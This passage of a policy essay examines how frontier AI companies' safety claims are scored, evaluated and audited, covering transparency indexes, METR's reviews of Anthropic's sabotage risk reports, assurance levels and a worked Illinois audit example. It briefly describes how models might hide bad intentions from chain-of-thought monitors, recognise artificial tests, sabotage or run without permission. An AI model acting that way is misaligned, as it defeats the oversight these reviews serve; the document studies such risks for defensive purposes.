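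A narrower approach is to score companies against their own promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed rubric to score the 16 companies that eventually signed the eight commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

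The researchers scored only what companies had disclosed, and the commitments didn't require any report on weight security, so the 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their weights. The zeros are better evidence of a flaw in the commitments, and the researchers recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose how they meet them.

Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so companies could improve a good deal just by adopting one another's practices. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept. The grades cover only the written frameworks, so a company could score well without following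 its own.

The Future of Life Institute based its assessment of frameworks on indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the work by Stelling and colleagues, and also drew on SaferAI's evidence. The institute's experts did their own grading, but a company's poor results in both rankings are not fully independent of each other.

| Scorer | What the score measures | Companies | Latest results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
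| Wan and colleagues | How many of 100 facts a company discloses | 13 | 14 to 95 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' view of safety practices, mostly from public evidence | 9 | 0.33 to 2.66; an A is 4.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that a company kept the White House commitments | 16 | Average 52%, highest 83% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Quality of the written safety framework | 12 | 8% to 35% |

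### How weights decide who comes first

Anyone who combines several scores into one has to decide how much each should count. Suppose an index covers testing, security and incident reporting.

| | Testing | Security | Incident reporting | Equal weights | Testing counts half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Company B | 55 | 70 | 60 | 61.7 | 60 |

Company B leads if the three areas count equally, and Company A leads if testing counts for half and the others for a quarter each. The order changes once testing counts for more than about 36%, only slightly above its equal share of 33%. Reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about how to weight testing, so the index can't show which company is ahead.

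In the Future of Life Institute's ranking, Z.ai finished two places above xAI, but its letter grade was higher in only one of the six areas, current harms. In the other five, xAI's grade was the same or better. A reader who cares mostly about how companies assess dangerous abilities could reasonably put xAI ahead. Anthropic's first place depends much less on which areas a reader values, because the institute ranked it first in every area except risk assessment, where OpenAI led.

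An index weights its indicators even if it doesn't state the weights. The institute lets each expert decide how much each indicator matters within its area, but the six areas count equally and contain between four and ten indicators each. If an expert gave equal weight to every indicator within an area, one of the four governance indicators would count two and a half times as much as one of the ten on information sharing.

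Averages also let a strength make up for a weakness that it can't offset in practice. Company A's excellent testing helps little if thieves can copy its model. An index could set a minimum score for each area and keep companies that miss any minimum out of the top ranks, whatever their average. A simpler safeguard is to publish the area scores with the total, so that readers can apply their own weights and see whether the ranking changes.

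### Openness and safety

A score can measure how much a company discloses or how safely it behaves, and many rankings mix the two. The Future of Life Institute says it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official company reports are true. It can't assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

How a scorer treats missing information can change which company ranks higher. Suppose an index covers ten safety practices. Company A reports on all ten, and seven are good. Company B reports on only six, all of them good. If the scorer counts undisclosed practices as failures, Company A leads by 70% to 60%. If the scorer counts only disclosed practices, Company B leads by 100% to 70%. Company B's true score could be anywhere from 60% to 100%, so the scorer should publish that range and not rank either company above the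 other.

Scoring undisclosed items as failures encourages companies to disclose more, but it turns a safety score into a measure of openness. Leaving those items out of the score is worse, because a company can then raise its score by omitting its worst results.

A company can also lose marks for being candid when its score depends on what it discloses. The Future of Life Institute's indicator on major safety incidents relies on those that have become public, so experts may mark down a company that admits to an incident but not a rival that kept a similar one quiet. They also consider how the company responded.

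Participants in the G7 scheme made this argument when researchers showed them a draft scoring system in Tokyo in June 2025. Several objected strongly, and the OECD reports a wider concern that rankings would penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part. Companies have an interest in not being ranked, so their objection needs support from independent sources.

The record of the transparency index, however, mostly suggests that ranking companies encourages disclosure. After the first edition ranked companies in 2023, 14 developers submitted reports for the second. On average, each made new information public on nearly 17 of the 100 indicators. The index gives credit for disclosing a fact even if it is unflattering, so candour doesn't lower a company's score. The effect may not last, since scores fell in 2025. Wan and colleagues noticed that five of the largest developers ranked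 in the middle, and suggest that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one.

A regulator could therefore publish two scores. One would rate how completely a company answered, with full marks for reporting a failure properly. The other would rate safety, counting only practices that someone outside the company has tested or checked. A company's two scores can differ widely. Wan and colleagues placed DeepSeek in the same middle group as Anthropic and OpenAI for openness, while the Future of Life Institute's experts gave it an F for safety about seven months later. DeepSeek had published no safety framework, which lowers a company's score far more in a safety index than in one that also covers data, computing power and business use.

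### What would make reports comparable

The easiest way to improve comparisons is to ask each company questions suited to its role, as the G7 scheme already does. Tailoring the questions avoids meaningless comparisons, such as comparing how a telecoms company and a frontier developer train models, but it does little to help an official compare two frontier developers.

Fixed templates make reports easier to compare. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* says that participants in the first round asked for drop-down menus and clearer guidance. Bogen and colleagues suggest giving examples of good answers and asking follow-up questions that require specifics, such as who decides in a high-risk situation and at what stage someone has to approve a product. They also want companies to answer within the form instead of linking elsewhere, even if that means pasting in text they have already published.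 But companies soon learn which phrases satisfy a template, so their answers will probably grow more alike over time, whether or not their practices do.

Common metrics would let readers compare results as well as procedures. A rule requiring them has to set the test conditions too. For dangerous abilities, it could require scores for both a single attempt and the best of five, which would show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The STREAM checklist already covers much of this for biological and chemical tests. However, companies may work on whatever the metrics measure and neglect the rest.

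In machine-readable filing, companies submit each answer as labelled data, with separate fields for items such as the score and the number of tries. Companies listed on US stock exchanges already file their accounts this way. A program could use the labels to find every company that gave a score without the number of tries, which now takes days of reading. Wan and colleagues found that AI agents helped them locate company disclosures, but they still had to review every item themselves. Labelled data would save much of that work. It would also make bad rankings easier to produce, because software can sort scores even when they come from unrelated tests.

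The strongest remedy is for one outside body to run the same tests on every company's models. This largely removes differences in effort, tools and scoring, and stops companies from hiding bad results. The Future of Life Institute uses several tests of this kind in its "current harms" area, including Stanford University's HELM Safety benchmark. The shared repository promised in the Paris Call could hold such results for many more models.

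Outside tests have limits too. A body with access only to public models can't test the models that companies use internally, or any model without its safeguards. If the body publishes its questions, they will end up in training data, so it has to keep some secret and replace them regularly. Its mistakes would affect every company at once. Testing a model also can't show who approved a release or how a company treats staff who raise concerns, so written reports are still needed for those.

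The best argument against uniform reports is that nobody yet knows which tests are right. A rule written in early 2025 might well have required the multiple-choice virology test that failed to show the improvement in OpenAI's o3. Companies would then have kept reporting that test and had less reason to develop a better one. The field also learns which methods work by having different companies try different ones.

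Strict forms may also put off small firms with few staff to fill them in, though this matters mainly in voluntary schemes. Some companies may prefer loose forms because they make comparison harder. Bogen and colleagues suggest that firms may resist comparison because it would expose where they lag behind their peers.

The scientific objection supports letting companies choose their tests, but they should still report how they ran them. A regulator can standardise how companies report the number of tries, the model version and the state of the safeguards now, because these details will matter whatever tests come into use. Bogen and colleagues propose a stable core of questions with modules that change as the technology does. When the regulator replaces a test, it should have companies report results from the old and new versions together for one round, so that readers can tell a change in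 the models from a change in the test.

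## Deciding how thoroughly a report is checked

Well-designed questions and a common format don't ensure that companies' answers are accurate, so whoever designs a reporting regime also has to decide how thoroughly the answers will be checked. The options range from a simple check that a clerk could do in an afternoon to the most thorough one, which nobody can yet do.

| Check | What the checker sees | What the checker can conclude | What the checker would miss |
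| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Form check | The submitted form | The company answered every question | Whether any answer is true |
| Company's own attestation | Whatever the person signing knows | The company stands behind its answers | Lies and honest mistakes |
| External evaluation | The model, and sometimes internal test results | What the model did in those tests | Abilities the testers failed to draw out; how the company behaves |
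| Outside review of the written risk assessment | The company's argument, often unredacted, and its answers to questions | Whether the evidence supports the conclusion | Facts that the company got wrong or left out |
| Compliance audit | Records, logs and staff, compared with stated criteria | Whether the company kept its promises in the areas examined | Areas nobody examined; careful concealment |
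| Continuous verification | Live data on models, computing hardware and decisions | Whether the promises still hold, even if the company tries to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The order is only rough, because people who test a model and people who read the company's argument about it look at different things, so each group can catch mistakes the other would miss.

### Complete forms and signed statements

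The OECD does only a form check on the G7 reports. Its staff check only eligibility, completeness and links, so a company that wrote "we take this seriously" in every box would pass. The OECD warns that listing a company under its HAIP Brand neither endorses the company's practices nor certifies that it follows the code. It can delist a company whose actions are inconsistent with its report, but the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a rival or a former employee.

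The attestation that companies give the OECD is so general that it is unlikely to be false. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how to ask for a better one. METR gave Anthropic a checklist of ten specific assumptions to confirm, including that the company had not quietly trained the model to be worse at a relevant skill.

One item concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. If a company penalises bad intentions in that text during training, the model may learn to leave them out, and anyone monitoring the text would then miss them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing suggests that the first answer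 was dishonest, but the mistake would have remained if the report had only needed a signature.

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object, and arranged to interview staff who had not seen the answers. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. An official could use both methods with very little effort.

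### Testing the model

The EU code requires companies to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models, in addition to the companies' own testing (European Commission, *Safety & Security Chapter*, Appendix 3.5). An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The company must give evaluators adequate time and adequate access, which can include access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the code, 20 business days is suitable for most risks and methods. The company may not store or analyse test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a model on the test questions.

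There are two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- The company could not find a qualified evaluator, even though it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified any it identified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

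The first exemption depends on the company's own judgement. If its staff fail to draw out a new ability, the model may look no more capable than the old one, and the company can then skip the outside test that would have revealed it. The second exemption is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but the code doesn't specify how much allowance a company must make for the missing test. The AI Office could at least ask to see the public call and the list of organisations that replied.

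Even when outsiders take part, their role varies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three functions. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing its methods or examining its whole argument. For robustness, they apply their own methods, which may include attacking the safeguards. In supplementation, they provide skills or staff the company lacks. A biologist who helps a company write better test questions does useful work but isn't checking anything on the public's behalf. A report that credits "outside experts" should therefore specify which of these functions they served.

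The Frontier Model Forum also concedes that each method has gaps. Rerunning tests is expensive, and models don't give the same answer every time. People who review only the design of a test can't see errors in how staff ran it. The results of an attack on the safeguards depend heavily on the attackers' skill.

Recent evaluations show that a short test may not establish much about a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's ability. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the existing trend.

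For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It added a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access, half the period that the EU code suggests. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. Someone who reads only that METR evaluated the model might assume that METR did much more of the testing itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are becoming harder to measure, which also makes companies' reports harder to check.

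Even a perfect test of a model would not show whether the company keeps its promises. Suppose a company has promised to test every model before staff use it, to keep the weights secure against organised criminals and to let a safety committee delay releases. An evaluator could spend a month testing the public model without learning whether the company had kept any of these promises.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. The tested model may be the best-behaved of several. The company may connect it to a new tool or loosen a filter a week after the test. The company may also protect its public service well but guard the model weights poorly.

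### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer looks for flaws in the company's written argument that a risk is low. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best record of what such reviews achieve.

The first, in October 2025, concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 might take on its own and that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts, an internal team's critique, sample test data and answers to follow-up questions. It argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might act on simple bad intentions without writing them down, so monitors might see little sign of them, but it still agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, largely because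 Anthropic had revised its report. Ordinary readers could not have checked the redactions, but METR confirmed that they were justified and accurately marked.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March 2026, covers the report on Claude Opus 4.6. The main dispute was over Anthropic's tests for bad behaviour. METR expected the model to recognise many of the scenarios as artificial, in which case good behaviour in them would prove little. It also learned privately that one experiment had methodological problems. The model probably scored lower on that test than reported, which was mildly reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments. After Anthropic revised the report, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR (2026) published reviews of both versions and recommends reading its review of the uncorrected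 report.

To show that Opus 4.6 could not do a researcher's job, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. According to its report, none believed that modest improvements to the surrounding tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. In its May 2026 review of the section on automated research, METR took this survey apart:

- The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have chosen the same answer.
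- Five employees first gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted only those five to clarify.
- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted the reply as a no.

Only a reviewer with access to Anthropic's notes could have caught the last of these. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this conclusion on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating research. An official who asked only whether the reviewer agreed would not learn how weak the evidence in Anthropic's report was.

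Anthropic's trust had not asked for an outside review of the August 2026 report, but METR reviewed two sections of it anyway. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Anthropic provided extensive additional data for the review of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more serious than a badly worded survey, because many safety promises take effect only when a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold.

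Greater access came with more redactions. Anthropic made no redactions to the lightweight October review. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative, saying that it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence it had to leave out. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself) gives the headline result that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers must trust METR for much of the reasoning behind this estimate.

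An assessor turns private facts into a public conclusion, so the company can keep its secrets and the public learns something it otherwise wouldn't. Buck, a writer on the forum LessWrong, calls this "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult. But outsiders can't repeat the assessor's reasoning, and a mistake may go unnoticed.

Anthropic has published reports for outsiders to review unusually often, but other companies have taken part in at least one exercise. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies could start operating without permission. According to Buck, METR deliberately made it very hard to compare the four. That may have helped persuade them to join, but it also means officials can't tell from the report which company is doing worst.

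Buck also separates producing facts from analysing them. METR's reviewers mostly analysed facts that Anthropic had supplied. They could see that a survey was weak, but in 2025 they could not directly verify the company's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into Opus 4. Someone has to examine the records to find out whether the underlying facts are right.

### Compliance audits and the four assurance levels

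A compliance auditor compares what a company did with stated criteria, such as its own safety framework or a law. The auditor might examine release checklists and access logs, and interview the staff who made the decisions. An Illinois law will require independent audits, but that requirement does not yet apply.

Confidence in an audit should depend partly on how much of the record the auditor examined. Suppose a company made 20 release decisions in a year and broke its own rules in two of them. An auditor who picks five decisions at random has a 55% chance of missing both breaches. The auditor would have to examine 15 to reduce that chance to about 5%. If the company chooses the five, it could leave out both breaches.

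Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how hard an auditor looked. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors could detect | What they would miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | The model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policies | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
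| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Also samples of training logs, computing records, decision records and staff interviews | Sloppiness, selective reporting, and broken promises in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their inner workings; any decision or process | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
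| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Accountants make a similar but simpler distinction. For limited assurance, they do a modest amount of work and report that nothing they saw suggested a serious error. For reasonable assurance, as in the yearly audit of a company's accounts, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. Reasonable assurance is still not a guarantee, and a determined fraudster can deceive the auditors.

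AAL-1 corresponds to limited assurance and shares its name. Brundage and colleagues give the example of auditors concluding that they "found no evidence" of a certain ability in a three-week evaluation. At AAL-2, auditors could state positively that they had reproduced the company's tests and that the company had followed its release procedure. Reasonable assurance has no exact counterpart on the scale. AAL-2 comes closest in the kind of statement it allows, though its auditors still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

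The wording of a conclusion doesn't by itself show the level of assurance behind it. In its 2025 and early 2026 reviews, METR stated positively that a risk was low, which sounds like reasonable assurance, but it accepted many of the company's facts without checking them. An official should require every outside checker to state the level of assurance along with the conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues recommend at least AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. In January 2026 they judged that auditing as they define it did not yet exist, though they counted METR's review of a sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if there was some investment in methods and in ways to protect trade secrets.

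At least one company has since moved in that direction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". A month earlier, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had set out a plan in which such teams would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments. If METR does that across the company, its work would resemble an AAL-2 audit. METR's November assessment used extensive internal data, as AAL-2 requires, but covered only one question, about the speed of AI research.

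### Verification that assumes the company may cheat

All of these checks work only if the company isn't hiding whole projects. At the highest levels, auditors don't assume this. One way they look for hidden projects is compute accounting, in which they track how the company uses its chips and look for unexplained computing time.

The accounts have to be very precise. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second, can do about 3 × 10^27 operations in a year. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 operations, or about 3% of that total. Accounts that leave 3% of the year's computing unexplained could therefore hide the training of a frontier model.

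Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea of very high assurance from arms control, and suggest that the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the start of 2026, but thought they might be achievable in early and late 2027 respectively if large investments began soon. An ordinary progress report doesn't need this much assurance. To confirm that outsiders tested three of four models, an auditor needs contracts, logs and a reliable list of models, and a company would take a large risk by falsifying all of them.

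Some monitoring is useful long before that, because findings go out of date. A regulator could already adopt the rule Brundage and colleagues want, under which each finding specifies the model version and safeguards it covers and lapses when those change.

### Is outside checking worth it?

Advocates argue that companies should not assess their own work. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies in other industries have a poor record of doing so. They add that publication alone can't solve the problem, because much of the evidence has to stay confidential and takes an expert to interpret. METR's reviews at a company that publishes more about its risks than most support this argument. Outside reviewers found a miscounted survey answer and prompted the correction of a mistaken assurance.

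Critics reply that the tests are immature, and they are largely right about external evaluation. When one evaluator can't find the upper limit of a model's ability, requiring a second may not reduce the uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum adds that results from different assessors are hard to compare without technical standards. The objection is much weaker for compliance audits, because checking whether a committee met before a release doesn't require new scientific methods.

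Leaks are a danger because auditors may see details that would help a rival or someone trying to get past the company's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary. Companies planning a merger face a similar problem and manage it by letting a small, separate team read sensitive files in a closed environment. Auditors could work the same way, on company premises or on monitored computers. These precautions reduce the risk of leaks but don't remove it.

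The cost of an audit matters mainly to smaller firms. A $1 million audit would add less than 1% to the cost of training a leading model, but a start-up whose model only just crosses a legal threshold would find it much harder to pay for.

Delay is a bigger problem. METR published its first review ten weeks after officially starting it, and its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took four weeks. Its November 2026 review covered models as they stood on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, and by then METR had evaluated the newer Mythos 5.1. A regulator that required a full review before every release would slow companies down considerably, but if it allowed the review to follow the release, it would often learn of a problem after the public had been exposed to it. A sensible compromise is to audit the company's procedures on a regular schedule and keep the checks before each release short.

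The hardest objection to answer is that weak checks create false comfort. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too little independence and too few staff, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. If so, a company could avoid stronger oversight by pointing to its embedded evaluators. METR's later doubts about the early warning threshold show that it will publicly disagree with Anthropic on an important point, but they don't answer the complaint about authority, because METR's access still comes from Anthropic.

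In the Carnegie study, Scott Singer and colleagues defend a middle position, "trust but verify", which they take from the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. The state lets companies design their own safety practices, because companies have most of the technical expertise, and government bodies verify their claims. This avoids writing today's immature tests into law and leaves the final check to government bodies, whose access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Two contributors to the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant to its case for trust.

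California relies much more on trusting companies' reports than on verifying them. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, and the Carnegie analysis acknowledges that the state needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, California can do the simple checks properly by rejecting incomplete reports and requiring a named executive to sign specific statements that staff can read. It could then use its limited auditing capacity on claims it can check against records, such as which models outsiders tested and who approved each release.

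## Carrying out an independent audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require outside audits of frontier developers. From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's main reporting duties and with its own safety framework. Nobody has yet carried out an audit under the Act, which contains little detail on method, so auditors will have to borrow from accounting and from research on how to review AI companies.

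### What the Illinois auditor has to examine

The Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California and takes effect in stages. From January 2027, large developers must register with the state's emergency management agency, and every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must make the risk summaries in their transparency reports machine-readable, which California and New York do not require. As in California, they must also send the state regular summaries of any risk assessments of internal use.

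From January 2028, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and internal use. Because the developer must comply with its framework, its own promises become legal duties, which gives the auditor something specific to check.

Law firms disagree about how much of the Act the audit covers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the audit covers only the section on frameworks. The Act's text supports the narrower reading, because it requires an audit of compliance with "this Section". That section also contains the transparency reports, the quarterly summaries and a ban on materially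 false statements about risk. It doesn't contain the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or the protections for whistleblowers, so an auditor could give a company a clean report even if the company hid an incident from the state that year.

### Fixing the criteria

An auditor first has to turn each duty or promise into a question they can answer with evidence. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) describes several ways to do this. The cheapest is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, but two reviewers may interpret the same promise differently. A more reliable method is to break each promise into controls, which are specific actions or safeguards that either exist or do not. For example, if a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after a model's release, the controls could be that two named employees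 monitor the safety case, staff review the threats every quarter, and a meeting takes place after each release.

Controls are easy to check, but a company can have them all in place and still break its promise. For example, it may name two employees to be responsible for a document that they never open. The company, or a firm it hires, would normally draw up the list of controls before the review, so it could also choose controls that are easy to meet. The auditor should therefore first ask whether the controls together would be enough to keep the promise.

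Some commitments are too vague for an auditor to test. For example, Anthropic's 2025 framework said that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before making certain decisions. Anthropic would have complied whether or not it asked anyone. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list such commitments, which would at least show readers how much of a framework the audit could not cover.

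Before seeing any results, the auditor should write down what each important term means and what will count as a serious failure. Otherwise the company can argue afterwards that an unfavourable result falls outside the definitions.

### Getting the documents

The Act entitles the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the Act. However, the company may impose security measures. It can require the auditor to read documents on its premises and keep them confidential, restrict note-taking and copying, and forbid the auditor from keeping or removing materials.

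These limits address a real security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. But an auditor who can't take notes or keep copies may later be unable to show what evidence supported a finding. Homewood and colleagues mention that companies can log every file a reviewer opens. If the company also had to preserve those files unchanged, a second auditor or a court could use the log to retrace the work.

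The Act doesn't specify who decides what is reasonably necessary. If a company refuses a request, the auditor's best response is to record the refusal in the report, which must describe the information reviewed anyway.

### Choosing which claims to test

After obtaining the documents, the auditor lists every claim about compliance that the company has made in its framework, transparency reports, summaries to the state and public statements. The list will be long. Zhu's study of revisions traced 61 commitments in one version of Anthropic's policy.

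Financial auditors often have too many items to check individually. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States, addresses this problem in *AS 2315*. Under that standard, auditors individually examine any item too important to risk leaving out of a sample, and may sample the rest. In an AI audit, the claims to examine individually would include those about testing the most capable models and protecting their weights.

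If a share *p* of the remaining claims is false and the auditor picks *n* of them at random from a long list, the chance of picking no false ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

- If 5% of claims are false, a sample of 59 misses them all with probability 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one.
- If 1% are false, the auditor needs a sample of 299 for the same chance, because 0.99^299 is about 5.0%.

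To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, an auditor needs a random sample of about 3 divided by the share of claims that are false. Shorter lists of claims need somewhat smaller samples. If a company makes only 100 claims and five are false, a sample of 45 is enough. If only one is false, the auditor has to examine 95.

If 5% or more of a company's claims were false, an auditor who checked a sample of 59 would probably find at least one false claim. Finding none doesn't prove that the other claims are true. Whether a 5% error rate is acceptable depends on the claims. The PCAOB suggests that an auditor who relies heavily on a financial control might tolerate a failure rate of 5% or less, but a company that fails to test 5% of its models may have skipped the most dangerous one.

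The calculation is valid only if the company doesn't pick the sample, because a company that does can hand over 59 true claims and cut the auditor's chance of finding a problem from 95% to zero. The PCAOB requires that every item have a chance of selection, so the auditor should list the claims and draw the random numbers. The sample should also cover the whole year, because Homewood and colleagues warn that staff may behave better around the time of an expected review.

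An auditor can also examine a false claim without recognising it as false, and the PCAOB warns that this can happen even when the auditor examines every item. If the auditor spots only half of the false claims examined, a sample of 59 gives a 78% chance of catching one instead of 95%, and the auditor needs a sample of 119 to restore the 95% chance. A larger sample doesn't help with an error the auditor can't spot, such as a flaw in a biology test that only a biologist would notice.

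A sample of a company's claims can't include anything the company left out, so accountants look for omissions by starting from a different source. To find unrecorded sales, they pick shipping documents and check whether each has a matching sale in the books. An auditor of an AI company can similarly start from records of computing use and check whether every large training run has a matching model in the company's report.

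### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a fictional firm, Company X, writes in its report for 2028, "Every new model was tested before internal use." It attaches a list of eight models.

The auditor first defines the terms. A "new model" is any model whose weights the company has substantially changed by training. "Tested" means that staff finished every test named in the framework, on the version that other staff later used, and signed off on the results. "Internal use" begins with the first request from anyone outside the testing team.

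The auditor then compares several kinds of evidence, since each is weak by itself.

| Evidence | Would support the claim | Would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing records | Every large training run leads to a model on the company's list | A finished run with no model on the list |
| Test reports and raw logs | Complete tests of the exact version that staff used | Tests of an earlier version, or a report with no logs behind it |
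| Access logs | First use by other staff comes after sign-off | An earlier request |
| Approval records | A dated approval that cites the results | An approval that predates the results |
| Staff interviews | Engineers describe waiting for clearance | An engineer remembers using a model under a code name before its tests |
| Rerun tests | The saved model gets about the same scores | Scores differ by more than chance would explain |

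The auditor should take the dates directly from the logging system, because anyone can retype the date on a report. To confirm that two files contain the same version of a model, the auditor can compare their digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the contents of each file. If a file changes, so does its code.

Homewood and colleagues note that employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation, expect nothing to change or stand to gain financially from a release. The auditor should therefore choose whom to interview, speak to them privately and include people who used the models as well as the managers who approved them.

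An auditor can't ignore a missing log. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor who can't examine an item considers whether treating it as a failure would change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor looks for other evidence. The auditor must also consider whether the reason for the gap casts doubt on the company's honesty.

At Company X, the auditor finds a ninth model, Model J, in the computing records that is missing from the list. Because there are only nine models, the auditor checks them all, and seven pass. Staff started using Model H on 9 May, before its tests finished on 14 May. Model J has no test records, and about 40 engineers had used it since September. The company explains that it considered Model J a variant of Model G, which it had tested.

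The auditor might word the finding like this:

> The company's claim is false. In 2028 it gave staff access to nine new models and finished the required tests beforehand for seven. Staff used Model H for five days before its tests ended. The company never tested Model J, because it regarded the model as a variant of Model G. We disagree, because the company had trained Model J for three more months. We consider the failure to test Model J a material deviation. We recommend that the access system block any model without a signed test record.

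A softer version might read, "The company tested its models before internal use, with limited exceptions." That is arguably true, but it leaves out that one model went untested and that the company's list was incomplete.

The causes of failures matter as well as their number. The PCAOB tells auditors to consider whether an error came from carelessness, a misunderstanding or fraud. The delay with Model H may have come from carelessness, and Model J may reflect an honest disagreement about what counts as new. If the auditor found that someone had deleted Model J from the list a week before the audit, the auditor would need to recheck every other document from the same team.

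### Grading and publishing the result

The Act requires the audit report to contain:

- a description of whether the company has "substantially complied";
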